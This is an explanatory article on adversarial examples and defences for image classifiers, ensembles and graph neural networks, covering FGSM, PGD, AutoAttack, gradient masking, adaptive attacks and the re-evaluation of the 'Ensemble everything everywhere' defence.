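# Robustness of ensembles and graph neural networks against adversarial examples

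## Adversarial examples, ensembles and graph neural networks

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning classifier mislabel it. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the pixels of a photograph by about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. The change was too small for a person to notice, but GoogLeNet, a strong image classifier of the time, gave the photograph a different label. A decade of work on defences has made such attacks harder but has not ended them.

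Ensembles and graph neural networks (GNNs) can both use redundancy as a defence against adversarial examples. An ensemble runs several models on the same input and combines their answers, so an attacker may have to fool many models at once. A GNN classifies an item partly from the items linked to it, for example by using a research paper's citations to help identify its subject. These neighbours may provide evidence that the attacker does not control. Both defences can fail, because models trained on the same data may make the same mistakes and an attacker who can add links can choose an item's neighbours.

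### Budgets, and why small changes are enough

"Slightly" needs a number. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give the usual definition. A classifier $g$ computes a score $g_k$ for each class $k$ and outputs the class with the highest score. Let $x$ be an image that $g$ correctly puts in class $c$. Then $z$ is an adversarial example if

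$$\arg\max_k g_k(z) \neq c, \qquad d(x,z) \le \epsilon, \qquad z \in [0,1]^n.$$

Here $d$ is a measure of distance and $\epsilon$ is the attacker's budget. The last condition ensures that $z$ is a valid image, with $n$ pixel values between 0 and 1. To find such a $z$, an attacker usually picks a loss $L$ that grows as the correct class's score falls relative to the others, and maximises $L(g(z),c)$ within the budget.

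Most work on images uses one of two distances. The $L_\infty$ distance is the largest change to any single pixel value, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every value by up to 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The $L_2$ distance is the Euclidean length of the change (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), and an attacker can concentrate the change on a few pixels or spread it over all of them. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the common budgets are 8/255 in $L_\infty$ and 0.5 in $L_2$.

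Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear classifier to explain why such budgets suffice. Suppose a classifier computes $w^\top x + b$ and outputs "cat" if the result is positive and "dog" otherwise. Its input is a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values. Every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and a picture of a cat scores +0.90. With an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255, about 0.031, the attacker moves each value by the full budget against the sign of its weight. Each move lowers the score by only 0.0003, but all 3,072 together lower it by 0.96, assuming that no pixel hits the end of its range. The picture now scores −0.06, so the classifier outputs "dog". Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel, typically shifting the score by less than 0.02.

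In general the score changes by $\epsilon m n$, where $m is the average size of a weight and $n$ is the number of inputs, so a tiny change to each input can change the score a lot when there are many inputs. The effect also depends on how distance is measured. With an $L_2$ budget of 0.5, the best attack on the same picture lowers the score by $\epsilon\|w\|_2 \approx 0.28$ to +0.62, and the model still classifies the picture as a cat.

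Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks, though not linear, behave almost linearly over short distances. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) treats the network's loss as linear around the image and takes one step of size $\epsilon$ along the sign of the loss gradient. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, FGSM with a large $\epsilon$ of 0.25 per pixel made an otherwise accurate network misclassify 89.4% of the altered images.

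### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats that step many times with a smaller stride. For an $L_\infty$ budget it runs as follows.

1. Start at the original image, or at a random point within the budget around it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. Its sign gives, for each pixel, the direction that raises the loss.
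3. Move every pixel by a fixed small step in that direction.
4. Project: put any pixel that has left its permitted range back to the nearest permitted value. Return to step 2.

Each step computes $x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right)$, where $\alpha$ is the step size, $\theta$ the network's parameters, $y$ the correct label and $\Pi$ the projection. With a budget of 8 and steps of 2, a pixel that starts at 100 can reach 108 in four steps. A fifth step would take it to 110, but the projection returns it to 108. On a linear classifier the result is the same as FGSM's because the gradient never changes, whereas on a network it changes between steps, so the extra steps produce a stronger attack.

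Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made PGD the basis of a defence. Adversarial training, in their formulation, means solving

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right],$$

where $S$ is the set of changes that the budget permits. The inner maximisation is the attack. The outer minimisation is ordinary training, except that it runs on attacked images: for each batch, the trainer runs PGD against the network as it currently stands, replaces the images with the results, and updates the parameters on those. The theorem that would justify this update assumes a smooth function and exact maximisers, and real networks offer neither, but in the experiments the adversarial loss fell steadily all the same.

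Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy, the share of test items that a classifier labels correctly without an attack. On CIFAR-10, a wide network's clean accuracy was 95.2% after normal training and 87.3% after adversarial training with an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255. The adversarially trained network's robust accuracy, the share still correct under the strongest attack tried, was 45.8%, measured with twenty steps of PGD. The same network scored 56.1% against FGSM and 50.0% against seven steps of PGD, so the robust accuracy reported depends on which attacks are tried. Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023) point out in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* that attacks give an upper bound on robustness. A lower bound requires a certificate, a proof that no change within the budget alters a particular prediction.

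### AutoAttack

For some time it was unclear how good an upper bound PGD gives. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the runs ended at very similar losses, which suggested that other gradient-based attacks would do little better. Croce and Hein found that PGD could still fail badly. One weakness is its fixed step size. Another is the usual cross-entropy loss, whose gradient shrinks to zero when a network is extremely confident, leaving the attacker no direction to follow even when adversarial examples are close by.

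Their remedy, AutoAttack, is a fixed set of four attacks that leaves the evaluator nothing to tune. Two are versions of PGD that halve their step size when progress stalls. One uses cross-entropy, and the other uses a loss built from ratios of score differences, which stays the same when all the network's scores are multiplied by a constant. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and searches at random with up to 5,000 queries. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

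Using varied attacks is worthwhile because some expose weaknesses that others miss. Against one CIFAR-10 defence with 81.3% clean accuracy, the cross-entropy version left robust accuracy at 79.7%, while the ratio-based version cut it to 41.2%. Against another, FAB failed on every image, while Square Attack reduced accuracy from 79.3% to 20.4%. Croce and Hein ran the battery on 49 published models without random components, and in all but one case it gave a lower robust accuracy than the defence's own paper had reported. The gap exceeded ten percentage points in 13 cases. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model held up comparatively well, dropping from 47.0% to 44.0%.

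AutoAttack has since become the standard test behind RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended image classifiers. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) takes 98 CIFAR-10 models, published between 2018 and 2024, from this leaderboard. The most robust of them at 8/255 has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy, while the best undefended classifiers reach 99.5% clean accuracy. The leading model therefore misclassifies about a quarter of the attacked test images. A defence built on redundancy is worth having only if it improves on that or matches it with less computation.

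### What the attacker knows, and when the attacker acts

The US standards institute, NIST (2025), classifies attackers by how much they know about the system. A white-box attacker knows the whole system, including its architecture, parameters and training data. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing beyond the model's responses to queries. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, and might know the architecture but not the parameters, or the model and its parameters but not the training data. White-box access is a strong assumption, and NIST's main reason for studying it is to test systems against the worst case. NIST also classes adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the specific defence they face, as white-box.

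In a transfer attack, an attacker without access to the target computes adversarial examples on a substitute model and tries them on the target. These attacks can be much weaker than attacks computed on the target itself. Seven steps of PGD computed directly on Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network reduced its accuracy to 50.0%. Its accuracy was 64.2% when the same attack was computed on an independently trained copy that was also adversarially trained, and 86.0%, just below its accuracy on clean images, when the copy was normally trained. Results against transfer attacks from normally trained models therefore give very little evidence of how a defence would perform against a better-informed attacker.

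Attacks also differ in when the attacker changes the data. An evasion attack changes it after training, when the model is in use. A poisoning attack changes it before training, so the model learns from corrupted data.

### Ways to combine models

An ensemble can turn the answers of its models, called members, into one answer in several ways. Suppose three members classify a picture of a cat as either "cat" or "dog", and give "cat" probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1. An averaged ensemble takes the mean, 0.43, and answers "dog", because one very confident member outweighs two mildly confident ones. A majority vote counts only each member's top choice and answers "cat", two to one. A randomised ensemble picks one member at random for each query, so it answers "cat" two times in three.

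A mixture of experts adds a gate, another small network that sets the members' weights based on the input. If the gate has learned that the third member is unreliable on such pictures and sets weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the weighted mean is 0.55 and the answer is "cat". But the gate receives the same altered input as the members, so an attacker can also target the gate and try to shift the weight onto whichever member is easiest to fool.

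The attacker's task depends on which of these rules the ensemble uses. If the members vote, the attacker must fool more than half of them. If the ensemble averages their outputs, pushing one member's output to an extreme can be enough. If it picks a member at random for each query, an input that fools one of three members still works a third of the time, and an attacker who can repeat the query can keep trying until it works. Under all three rules, the ensemble improves robustness only if inputs that fool one member tend not to fool the others.

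In an early test of ensembles, Goodfellow and colleagues trained twelve MNIST networks that differed only in their random seed. FGSM examples designed against the whole ensemble gave it an error rate of 91.1%. Examples designed against just one member still gave 87.9%, so the other eleven networks added almost no protection. This is strong evidence against averaging near-identical, undefended models as a defense. The experiment did not test ensembles whose members are trained to differ or are each trained adversarially.

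### Graph neural networks

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, such as papers joined by citations, users by friendships, or atoms by bonds. In a graph neural network (GNN), each node carries a list of numbers, and each layer replaces that list with a combination of the node's own numbers and its neighbours'. The survey *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (Bahi, 2026) identifies two properties that distinguish GNNs from ordinary networks. The order of the neighbours makes no difference, and every node uses the same learned update, so one trained model can run on graphs of any size. After $k$ layers, a node's numbers depend on everything up to $k$ edges away.

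The simplest widely used version is the graph convolutional network (GCN), which Kipf and Welling (2016) introduced in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*. One layer computes

$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\tilde D^{-1/2}\,\tilde A\,\tilde D^{-1/2}\,H^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\right).$$

Row $i$ of $H^{(l)}$ is the vector for node $i$ at layer $l$, and the first layer starts from the node's raw features, such as which words a paper contains. The matrix $\tilde A$ has a 1 wherever two nodes share an edge, and also links each node to itself. $\tilde D$ holds the number of links per node, $W^{(l)}$ holds the learned weights, and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function. For each node $i$, the layer sums the vectors of the node and its neighbours, weighting the vector of node $j$ by $1/\sqrt{d_i d_j}$, where $d_i$ and $d_j$ are the link counts of the two nodes.

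A small example shows why a GCN might be robust. Each node carries one number, positive for papers on machine learning and negative for papers on biology, and the layer omits $W$ and $\sigma$. A machine-learning paper has the value +0.3, and its two neighbours have +1.0 and +0.8. If each of the three nodes has three links, including one to itself, every weight is 1/3 and the layer outputs +0.7 for the paper. Suppose an attacker rewrites the paper and lowers its value by 0.9, to −0.6. A classifier that used only the paper's value would switch to biology, but the GCN's output falls only to +0.4 and keeps the right sign. This protection depends on the two neighbours being real, and it does not work against attackers who edit edges.

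Most research on attacks concerns node classification, in which the model labels the nodes of one large graph. In graph classification, each item is a whole graph, such as a molecule, and the model needs a further step, the readout, which pools the node values into one summary before the model assigns a label.

Averaging over neighbours helps if linked nodes tend to have the same label or similar features, which is called homophily. Citation networks have this property because papers mostly cite others on the same subject. Where homophily is weak, information from neighbours is misleading even without an attacker, and Bahi finds this a recurring problem across applications.

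Evasion and poisoning are also harder to distinguish on graphs. In Kipf and Welling's set-up, the nodes to classify are already in the graph during training, with their features and edges, and only their labels are missing. Someone who adds an edge to a test node before training therefore alters the training data too. Mujkanovic and colleagues formulate both attacks as a single problem, in which the attacker chooses a changed graph $\tilde A$, within a limit on the number of altered edges, to maximise the loss of the model $f_{\theta^*}(\tilde A, X)$, where $X$ holds the node features. For evasion, the parameters $\theta^*$ come from training on the clean graph and stay fixed. For poisoning, they come from training on $\tilde A$, which makes the search harder because each change the attacker considers leads to a different trained model.

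The natural comparison for a GNN is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), an ordinary network that classifies each node from its own features and ignores the graph. Deleting the edge matrices from the GCN formula gives an MLP. An attacker who edits only edges cannot affect an MLP, so a defended GNN should stay above the MLP's clean accuracy. On Cora, a network of 2,708 papers in seven subject classes, Kipf and Welling's GCN reached 81.5% accuracy and the MLP 55.1%, with 20 labelled papers per class for training. An edge attack would have to lower the GCN's accuracy by about 26 points before the MLP became the better choice. On Pubmed, a larger citation network, the figures were 79.0% and 71.4%, a gap of less than eight points.

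## Adaptive attacks and gradient masking

Testing a classifier with an attack gives only an upper bound on its robust accuracy, because a better attack might succeed where that one failed. Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 test images correctly, and an attack with a budget of 8/255 fools it on 30 of those. Its robust accuracy is at most 60%, and could be much lower. If someone also proves that no change within the budget alters the classifier's correct label on 20 of the remaining 60 images, its robust accuracy is at least 20%. Whether the classifier is robust on the other 40 is unknown.

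In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) prefer proofs of robustness where they are available. But a proof covers only the specific images checked, and networks built to permit proofs had much lower estimated robustness than the best networks without them. For most defences, the evidence of robustness is therefore that attacks on them have failed. This is awkward because the defender has to show that no attack works, while a single successful attack is enough to break the defence. AutoAttack does not remove this difficulty. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) note that a high score under AutoAttack may reflect a strong defence or a weak attack, and that the procedure cannot distinguish the two.

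Without a proof of robustness, the best evidence comes from adaptive attacks, which target the particular defence under test. Carlini and colleagues adopt Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which assumes that the attacker knows the whole system except for a small secret that the defender can easily replace. New random numbers drawn for each query qualify as a secret, as long as the attacker knows their distribution. Standard attacks with default settings are a poor substitute for adaptive attacks because their designers tuned them on earlier defences.

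Evaluations that include adaptive attacks can still overestimate robustness. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined thirteen defences from leading conferences, including an ensemble trained for diversity. Almost all the original papers had tried adaptive attacks, but the team circumvented all thirteen defences with known techniques. A common fault was reusing an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adjusting it to the new one. The team concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, which is a reason for caution about results from any fixed set of attacks.

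### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when a defence makes its gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. For example, the linear cat-or-dog classifier from the previous section has 3,072 weights of ±0.01 and gives a certain cat picture a score of +0.90. Suppose a rounding step in front of it moves every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 1/16. A very small change to a pixel usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere, and PGD fails because it has no direction to follow.

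Adversarial examples still exist after the rounding. If the attacker moves every value by 8/255 against the sign of its weight, about half of the values cross a rounding threshold, and each of those jumps by 0.0625. The score falls by roughly 1,540 × 0.0625 × 0.01 ≈ 0.96, the same as without the rounding, and the classifier outputs "dog".

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) distinguish three ways a defence's design can mask gradients. Gradients may be missing or wrong, as with rounding. They may be random, because the defence draws new random numbers for each query. Or they may shrink to nothing or grow without limit over a very long computation. Nine defences accepted at a 2018 conference claimed white-box robustness without a proof, and seven of them relied on one of these effects. Athalye and colleagues circumvented six of the seven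 completely and the other partially. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training was one of the two defences that did not rely on masking.

A common sign of gradient masking is that black-box attacks succeed more often than white-box ones. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so this result means the white-box attack is not working properly. Transfer attacks are useful for this comparison because they take their gradients from a model other than the target. On Mądry and colleagues' network, PGD did more damage when computed on the network itself than when transferred from a similar one, as it should. One defence in Croce and Hein's tests showed the opposite pattern. It stopped the gradient-based FAB attack completely but failed against Square Attack, which uses no gradients.

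Athalye and colleagues list four other warning signs:

- A single-step attack beats an iterative one.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradients do not.
- A larger budget does not make the attack more successful.
- An attack with no budget limit at all still fails on some images.

The absence of these signs proves little, because the list does not capture every case of gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues had cautioned that it might not. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) studied defences that inject random noise into a network, and objected that researchers had begun to treat the list as a sufficient test.

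### Repairing the attack

An attacker who suspects masking can often restore a useful gradient. For a component such as rounding, the method is to run the real defence forwards but to use a smooth stand-in when computing the gradient backwards. Athalye and colleagues call this backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). If the component $g$ changes its input only a little, so that $g(x) \approx x$, the stand-in can be the identity function, whose derivative is 1. The attacker then uses

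$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat x} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat x)}.$$

In the rounding example, this recovers the weights of the linear classifier, and the attacker needs only their signs. On a real network, each step is slightly inaccurate, so the attack usually takes more steps.

Randomness calls for a different repair, expectation over transformation (EOT). The attacker aims at the defence's average output over its random choices. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so at each step the attacker draws $n$ fresh sets of random choices $r_1, \dots, r_n$, computes a gradient for each and follows their mean:

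$$\bar g = \frac{g_1 + g_2 + \dots + g_n}{n}, \qquad g_k = \nabla_x F(x; r_k),$$

where $F(x; r)$ is the defence's output for image $x$ when its random choices are $r$.

Suppose the true average gradient for some pixel is +1, and the randomness adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 5. A single sample has the wrong sign about 42% of the time, so an attack that follows signs does little better than guessing. Averaging 100 samples reduces the standard deviation to 0.5 and the chance of a wrong sign to about 2%, but requires 100 gradient computations per step.

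The attacker also needs a suitable loss. Tramèr and colleagues ask that it be consistent, meaning that a higher loss always goes with a stronger attack. It is easy to choose an inconsistent loss for an ensemble. Suppose three members vote between two classes, and each member's margin is its score for the correct class minus its score for the wrong one. An attacker who focuses on one member might change the margins from 2, 2 and 2 to −10, 2 and 2. The average margin falls from 2 to −2, but the vote is still correct by two to one. Margins of −0.5, −0.5 and 3 make the vote wrong, even though their average is higher, at about 0.67. A consistent loss would target the median margin, because the vote is wrong exactly when that margin is negative.

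### Planting adversarial examples to test an attack

Even after these repairs, the attack may still be too weak. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) proposes testing the attack, for each test image, on a modified copy of the defence that is guaranteed to have adversarial examples.

1. Draw random points around the image, some well inside the budget and others exactly at its limit.
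2. Pass them through every layer of the defended network except the last, and record the resulting features.
3. Train a new last layer that outputs one class for the image and the inner points and another class for the points at the limit. If it cannot separate them perfectly, skip the image.
4. Run the original evaluation's attack on the modified network. Every point at the limit is now an adversarial example within the budget, so an attack that finds none has missed something that exists.
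5. Try about as many random points as the attack used queries. If these succeed nearly as often as the attack, the test was too easy to mean much.

Zimmermann and colleagues tested whether attacks could find planted adversarial examples, with a pass mark of 95% of images. The original evaluations of eleven out of thirteen published defences failed. In one of them, the attack found the planted example only 4% of the time. The evaluation code had let certain internal statistics of the network change during the attack. After they fixed this and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75, the attack found the planted example for every image, and the defence's robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to 1% or less.

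Passing the test is necessary but not sufficient for an evaluation to be reliable. One faulty evaluation passed because its attack was sound but the code called it with each image's predicted label instead of the true one. On images that the network already misclassified, the attack therefore sometimes corrected the error. Four of the improved attacks failed the test even though they had already broken their defences, which suggests that still stronger attacks exist. Failing the test discredits the evaluation but doesn't establish whether the defence is robust.

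### Ensemble everything everywhere

A recent defence was a good test of all these tools. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024), presented as a poster at a NeurIPS workshop that year, builds an ensemble out of a single network.

The defence first makes four copies of each image, 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across. It adds noise several times larger than the 8/255 budget, shifts the copies by a few pixels and slightly alters their contrast and colour. The network, a ResNet152 in the main experiments, receives all four copies at once. The ensemble consists of small linear classifiers, each predicting the class from a different inner layer.

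The case for using inner layers came from an experiment in which Fort and Lakshminarayanan attacked the final output of an ordinary ResNet152 and found that the classifiers on most inner layers kept nearly all of their accuracy. Attacks on early layers likewise had little effect on middle and late ones. But each attack targeted only one layer, so these were in effect transfer attacks between layers. They do not show how accurate the classifiers would remain if an attacker targeted all of them together.

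A rule called CrossMax combines the members' scores. Fort and Lakshminarayanan took the idea from Vickrey auctions, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so that one extreme bid has limited influence. If $Z_{ij}$ is member $i$'s score for class $j$, the rule computes

$$Z'_{ij} = Z_{ij} - \max_{c} Z_{ic}, \qquad Z''_{ij} = Z'_{ij} - \max_{m} Z'_{mj}, \qquad Y_j = \operatorname{median}_i Z''_{ij},$$

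and outputs the class with the largest $Y_j$. For members taken from inner layers, which differ in quality, the third-highest value replaces the median. In the example below, an attacker has pushed member C to an extreme score for "dog" on a picture of a cat. Each cell lists the scores for cat, dog and ship.

| Member | Raw scores | After subtracting the member's highest score | After subtracting each class's highest score |
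|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 2, 0 | 0, −2, −4 | 0, −2, −2 |
| B | 3, 2, 1 | 0, −1, −2 | 0, −1, 0 |
| C | 0, 12, 1 | −12, 0, −11 | −12, 0, −9 |
| Combined | Mean: 2.3, 5.3, 0.7 | | Median: 0, −1, −2 |

The mean gives "dog" and CrossMax gives "cat", so CrossMax does reduce the influence of a single extreme member. It also hides information from a gradient attack. If the attacker lowers A's cat score from 4 to 3.5, A moves closer to switching to "dog". But A's highest score falls by the same amount, so its cat entry stays at zero, and the combined scores for cat and dog do not change. The gradient of the difference between those two scores depends only on B, and as B changes, the median can switch abruptly to another member. Fort and Lakshminarayanan intended something like this and describe a "cat-and-mouse-like setup" for the attacker. However, a rule whose gradient is hard to follow may be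 no harder to fool.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan's ablation, which compares versions of the rule with parts left out, does not settle whether the rule adds robustness or only masks gradients. For ten ordinary networks at a budget of 4/255, robust accuracy was 4% with the plain median, 22% with both subtractions in the stated order, and 0% with the order reversed. They ran a similar comparison on the full defence and concluded that accidental masking was very unlikely. But these figures are all upper bounds on robust accuracy, because masked gradients may have made the attack fail on inputs that are still vulnerable.

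Without any adversarial training, three such self-ensembles combined reached 71.9% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48.2% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The evaluation used AutoAttack's version for randomised models at 8/255, on 128 CIFAR-10 and 512 CIFAR-100 test images. The best CIFAR-100 model on the RobustBench leaderboard at the time reached 42.7%. Light adversarial training raised the defence's robust accuracy to 78.1% on CIFAR-10 and 51.3% on CIFAR-100.

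### The re-evaluation, attack by attack

The February 2025 corrected version of *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) reports much lower robustness. The team trained the defence with its public code and first looked for gradient masking. They plotted the loss over a flat slice of the space around an image, and the surface was full of spikes. Holding the random choices fixed smoothed it considerably but left a marked local minimum where a gradient attack could get stuck. The original evaluation scored only 60% on the planted-example test.

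They then attacked 100 test images from each dataset at an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255 and averaged the results over ten runs, since the defence's outputs vary from query to query. The table gives the defence's accuracy under attack. Each line with a plus sign adds to the line above it.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
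| + computed on a copy that averages scores in place of CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| + gradients averaged over randomness (EOT) | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| + further steps, more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| AutoAttack's adaptive-step PGD, with the averaging copy and EOT | 16.4% | 16.8% |
| + a larger budget early in the search | 15.3% | 16.0% |
| + 1,000 steps in total | 13.8% | 15.9% |
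| Best of both attacks | 10.9% | 13.6% |

Plain PGD already did better than AutoAttack, probably because its many steps partly averaged out the noise. In the most informative test, Zhang and colleagues computed adversarial examples on a copy of the defence that averaged the members' scores instead of using CrossMax, then tried them on the real defence. If CrossMax gave real protection, it should have stopped many of them, but accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped by a further 21 points. CrossMax had therefore mostly made existing adversarial examples harder to find. This attack resembles BPDA, except that it replaces the component on the forward pass as well. Athalye and colleagues had found that full replacement worked badly or not at all on some earlier defences, which is another reason to adapt attacks to each defence.

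The last stage of the PGD attack used up to 100 gradient samples per step and replaced cross-entropy with a hinge loss. The second attack spends 30% of its steps at three times the budget of 8/255, 30% at twice the budget and the rest at the budget itself. The larger early budget is legitimate because it only helps the search find a promising direction, and the final image must still lie within 8/255.

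With only 100 images per dataset, the final figures could be off by several points, but a drop of 51 points on CIFAR-10 is far too large to be explained by sampling error. The remaining 11% and 14% are upper bounds. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network kept 44.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at the same budget. Zhang and colleagues did not test the larger models behind the highest published figures, or those with adversarial training, because neither the models nor their training code were public. There is some reason to doubt the adversarially trained models. Several defences that Tramèr and colleagues examined were less robust than adversarial training alone when their designers combined the two, because the attack used during training was too weak.

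### A bug in the first version

The first version of the re-evaluation, from November 2024, gave even lower figures, but they were wrong because its attack could exceed the limit of 8/255 on changes to the image. The attack ran for up to 20 rounds, and each round applied the limit relative to the previous round's output instead of the original image. A pixel value of 100 could reach 108 after one round and 116 after two. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, traced the error after failing to reproduce the attack. He measured changes of about 15.8/255 after two rounds and 30.5/255 after four. The possible maximum after 20 rounds was 160/255.

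The researchers acknowledged the mistake and withdrew the affected results. For the corrected version, they saved the final images to disk and evaluated them with a separate script against the original defence and data. This precaution takes little effort and works for any attack, because whether an image stays within the budget does not depend on how the attacker found it.

### Why meaningful-looking gradients were weak evidence

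The defence was appealing partly because attacks on it can produce images that make sense to people. Changes that fool an ordinary network usually resemble noise, but when Fort and Lakshminarayanan started from a plain grey image and followed their model's gradient towards "apple", something recognisable as an apple appeared. They proposed that a model whose adversarial examples usually make sense to people will also be robust. This idea had some basis, since many robust models do have gradients that people can interpret.

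Interpretable adversarial changes do not prove that a model is robust. Zhang and colleagues point to an earlier defence, ME-Net, which also gave interpretable changes but turned out to have only modest robustness. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan also produced recognisable pictures from ordinary pretrained classifiers, by building the change out of several resolutions at once and adding noise and small shifts during the search. Meaningful pictures can therefore come from the way the search is set up, even when the model is not robust.

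The image-generation runs also made much larger changes than 8/255, up to 128/255 when they started from a photograph. They show that following the gradients over long distances produces sensible images, but robustness at 8/255 depends on how the loss behaves close to the original image. At that scale, Zhang and colleagues found small spikes in the loss even after averaging over the randomness.

In a note of January 2025, Fort defends the method partly with results from a stronger version he built, which uses all 54 layers available for prediction in the ResNet152. He attacked it within the proper budget and obtained a preliminary robust accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100. The note gives few details of the attack, so this result is hard to compare with the 13.6% that the corrected re-evaluation found for the public version. Even if the result holds, 20% is less than half of the 48% originally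 claimed.

He also argues that some successful attacks may not really be attacks, because it is unfair to count the model's answer as an error if a change within 8/255 alters what people see. At a lecture in November 2024, he showed the audience two attacked images and a short list of classes to choose from. Most people took the altered house for a road and the altered sea for a mountain, as the model had. This is a reasonable objection to how the field measures robustness, but two images and a restricted choice of answers cannot show how often it applies. Zhang and colleagues found that some of their adversarial examples contained interpretable changes and others did not seem to. The note predates their corrected figures, and neither Fort nor Lakshminarayanan appears to have published a reply to them.

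## Do the members of an ensemble fail on the same inputs?

*Ensemble everything everywhere* took its members from the layers of a single network. Most ensembles combine separately trained models, and the argument for them is older and simpler. It has three premises:

1. An attack fools each member only some of the time.
2. The members fail independently, so a mistake by one does not make a mistake by another more likely.
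3. The attacker cannot aim at all the members together.

If an attack fools each of $k$ members independently with probability $p$, and $k$ is odd, a majority vote fails with probability

$$\sum_{j=(k+1)/2}^{k} \binom{k}{j}\, p^j (1-p)^{k-j}.$$

| Chance that the attack fools one member | Majority of 5 fails | Majority of 11 fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.163 | 0.078 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.683 | 0.753 |

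The top row shows the favorable case, where eleven members cut the failure rate to about a quarter of a single member's. When each member's failure rate is 0.6, adding members makes the vote fail more often. Undefended networks usually have even higher failure rates. FGSM caused an 89.4% error rate on MNIST, and at that rate a majority vote of five would fail 99% of the time even if the members failed independently.

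### Two theorems on equally good models

Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026) generalize the argument with two theorems in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*. A Rashomon set contains all the models of a given kind that perform almost as well as the best one, typically within 1–3% in accuracy. These models may rely on different features of the data, so it is reasonable to hope that they fail on different inputs.

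Take an odd number $k$ of these models and a fixed rule for altering inputs. Suppose the altered input fools each model with probability at most $p < 1/2$, and the failures are independent. Then

$$\Pr(\text{majority fails}) \le \left(2\sqrt{p(1-p)}\right)^k.$$

For $p = 0.3$, the bound is 0.65 with five models and 0.38 with eleven. The exact figures in the table are much lower, but the bound shows that the failure rate shrinks exponentially as the ensemble grows.

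The other theorem allows the failures to be related. If the correlation between any two models' failures is at most $\rho$, then

$$\Pr(\text{majority fails}) \le \frac{v}{v + \left(\tfrac12-p\right)^2}, \qquad v = p(1-p)\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right).$$

Here $v$ limits how much the share of fooled models can vary from input to input. Adding models lowers $v$ only to $p(1-p)\rho$, so the bound no longer falls to zero. For $p = 0.3$, the bound levels off at 0.34 if $\rho = 0.1$ and at 0.72 if $\rho = 0.5$. A single member fails 30% of the time, so once $\rho$ exceeds about 0.08, the theorem does not guarantee that even a very large ensemble fails less often.

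Shared failures set a floor on an ensemble's failure rate, though the bound may be pessimistic. Suppose an attack fools every member on 20% of inputs, and on the rest it fools each member independently with probability 0.125. Each member then fails on 30% of inputs. The attack fools a majority of five members on 21.3% of inputs and a majority of eleven on 20.1%, and adding more members can't bring the rate below 20%.

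Both theorems assume that the rule for altering inputs is fixed in advance, so $p$ and $\rho$ depend on the attack as much as on the models. A white-box attacker, who knows the ensemble, can choose a different rule. For example, the attacker might fool exactly three of five members on half of the inputs, spreading the failures evenly among the members, and leave the other inputs unchanged. Each member then fails on only 30% of inputs, but the majority vote fails on 50%, so the ensemble is worse than any of its members. The correlation between failures is only 0.29. The theorem for related failures still holds, but it guarantees only a failure rate below 69%.

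The condition $p < 1/2$ is also easy to break. Hsu and colleagues attacked small decision trees one at a time on three recidivism and credit datasets, flipping at most one yes-or-no feature per person. Accuracy fell by at least 60 percentage points for every tree but one.

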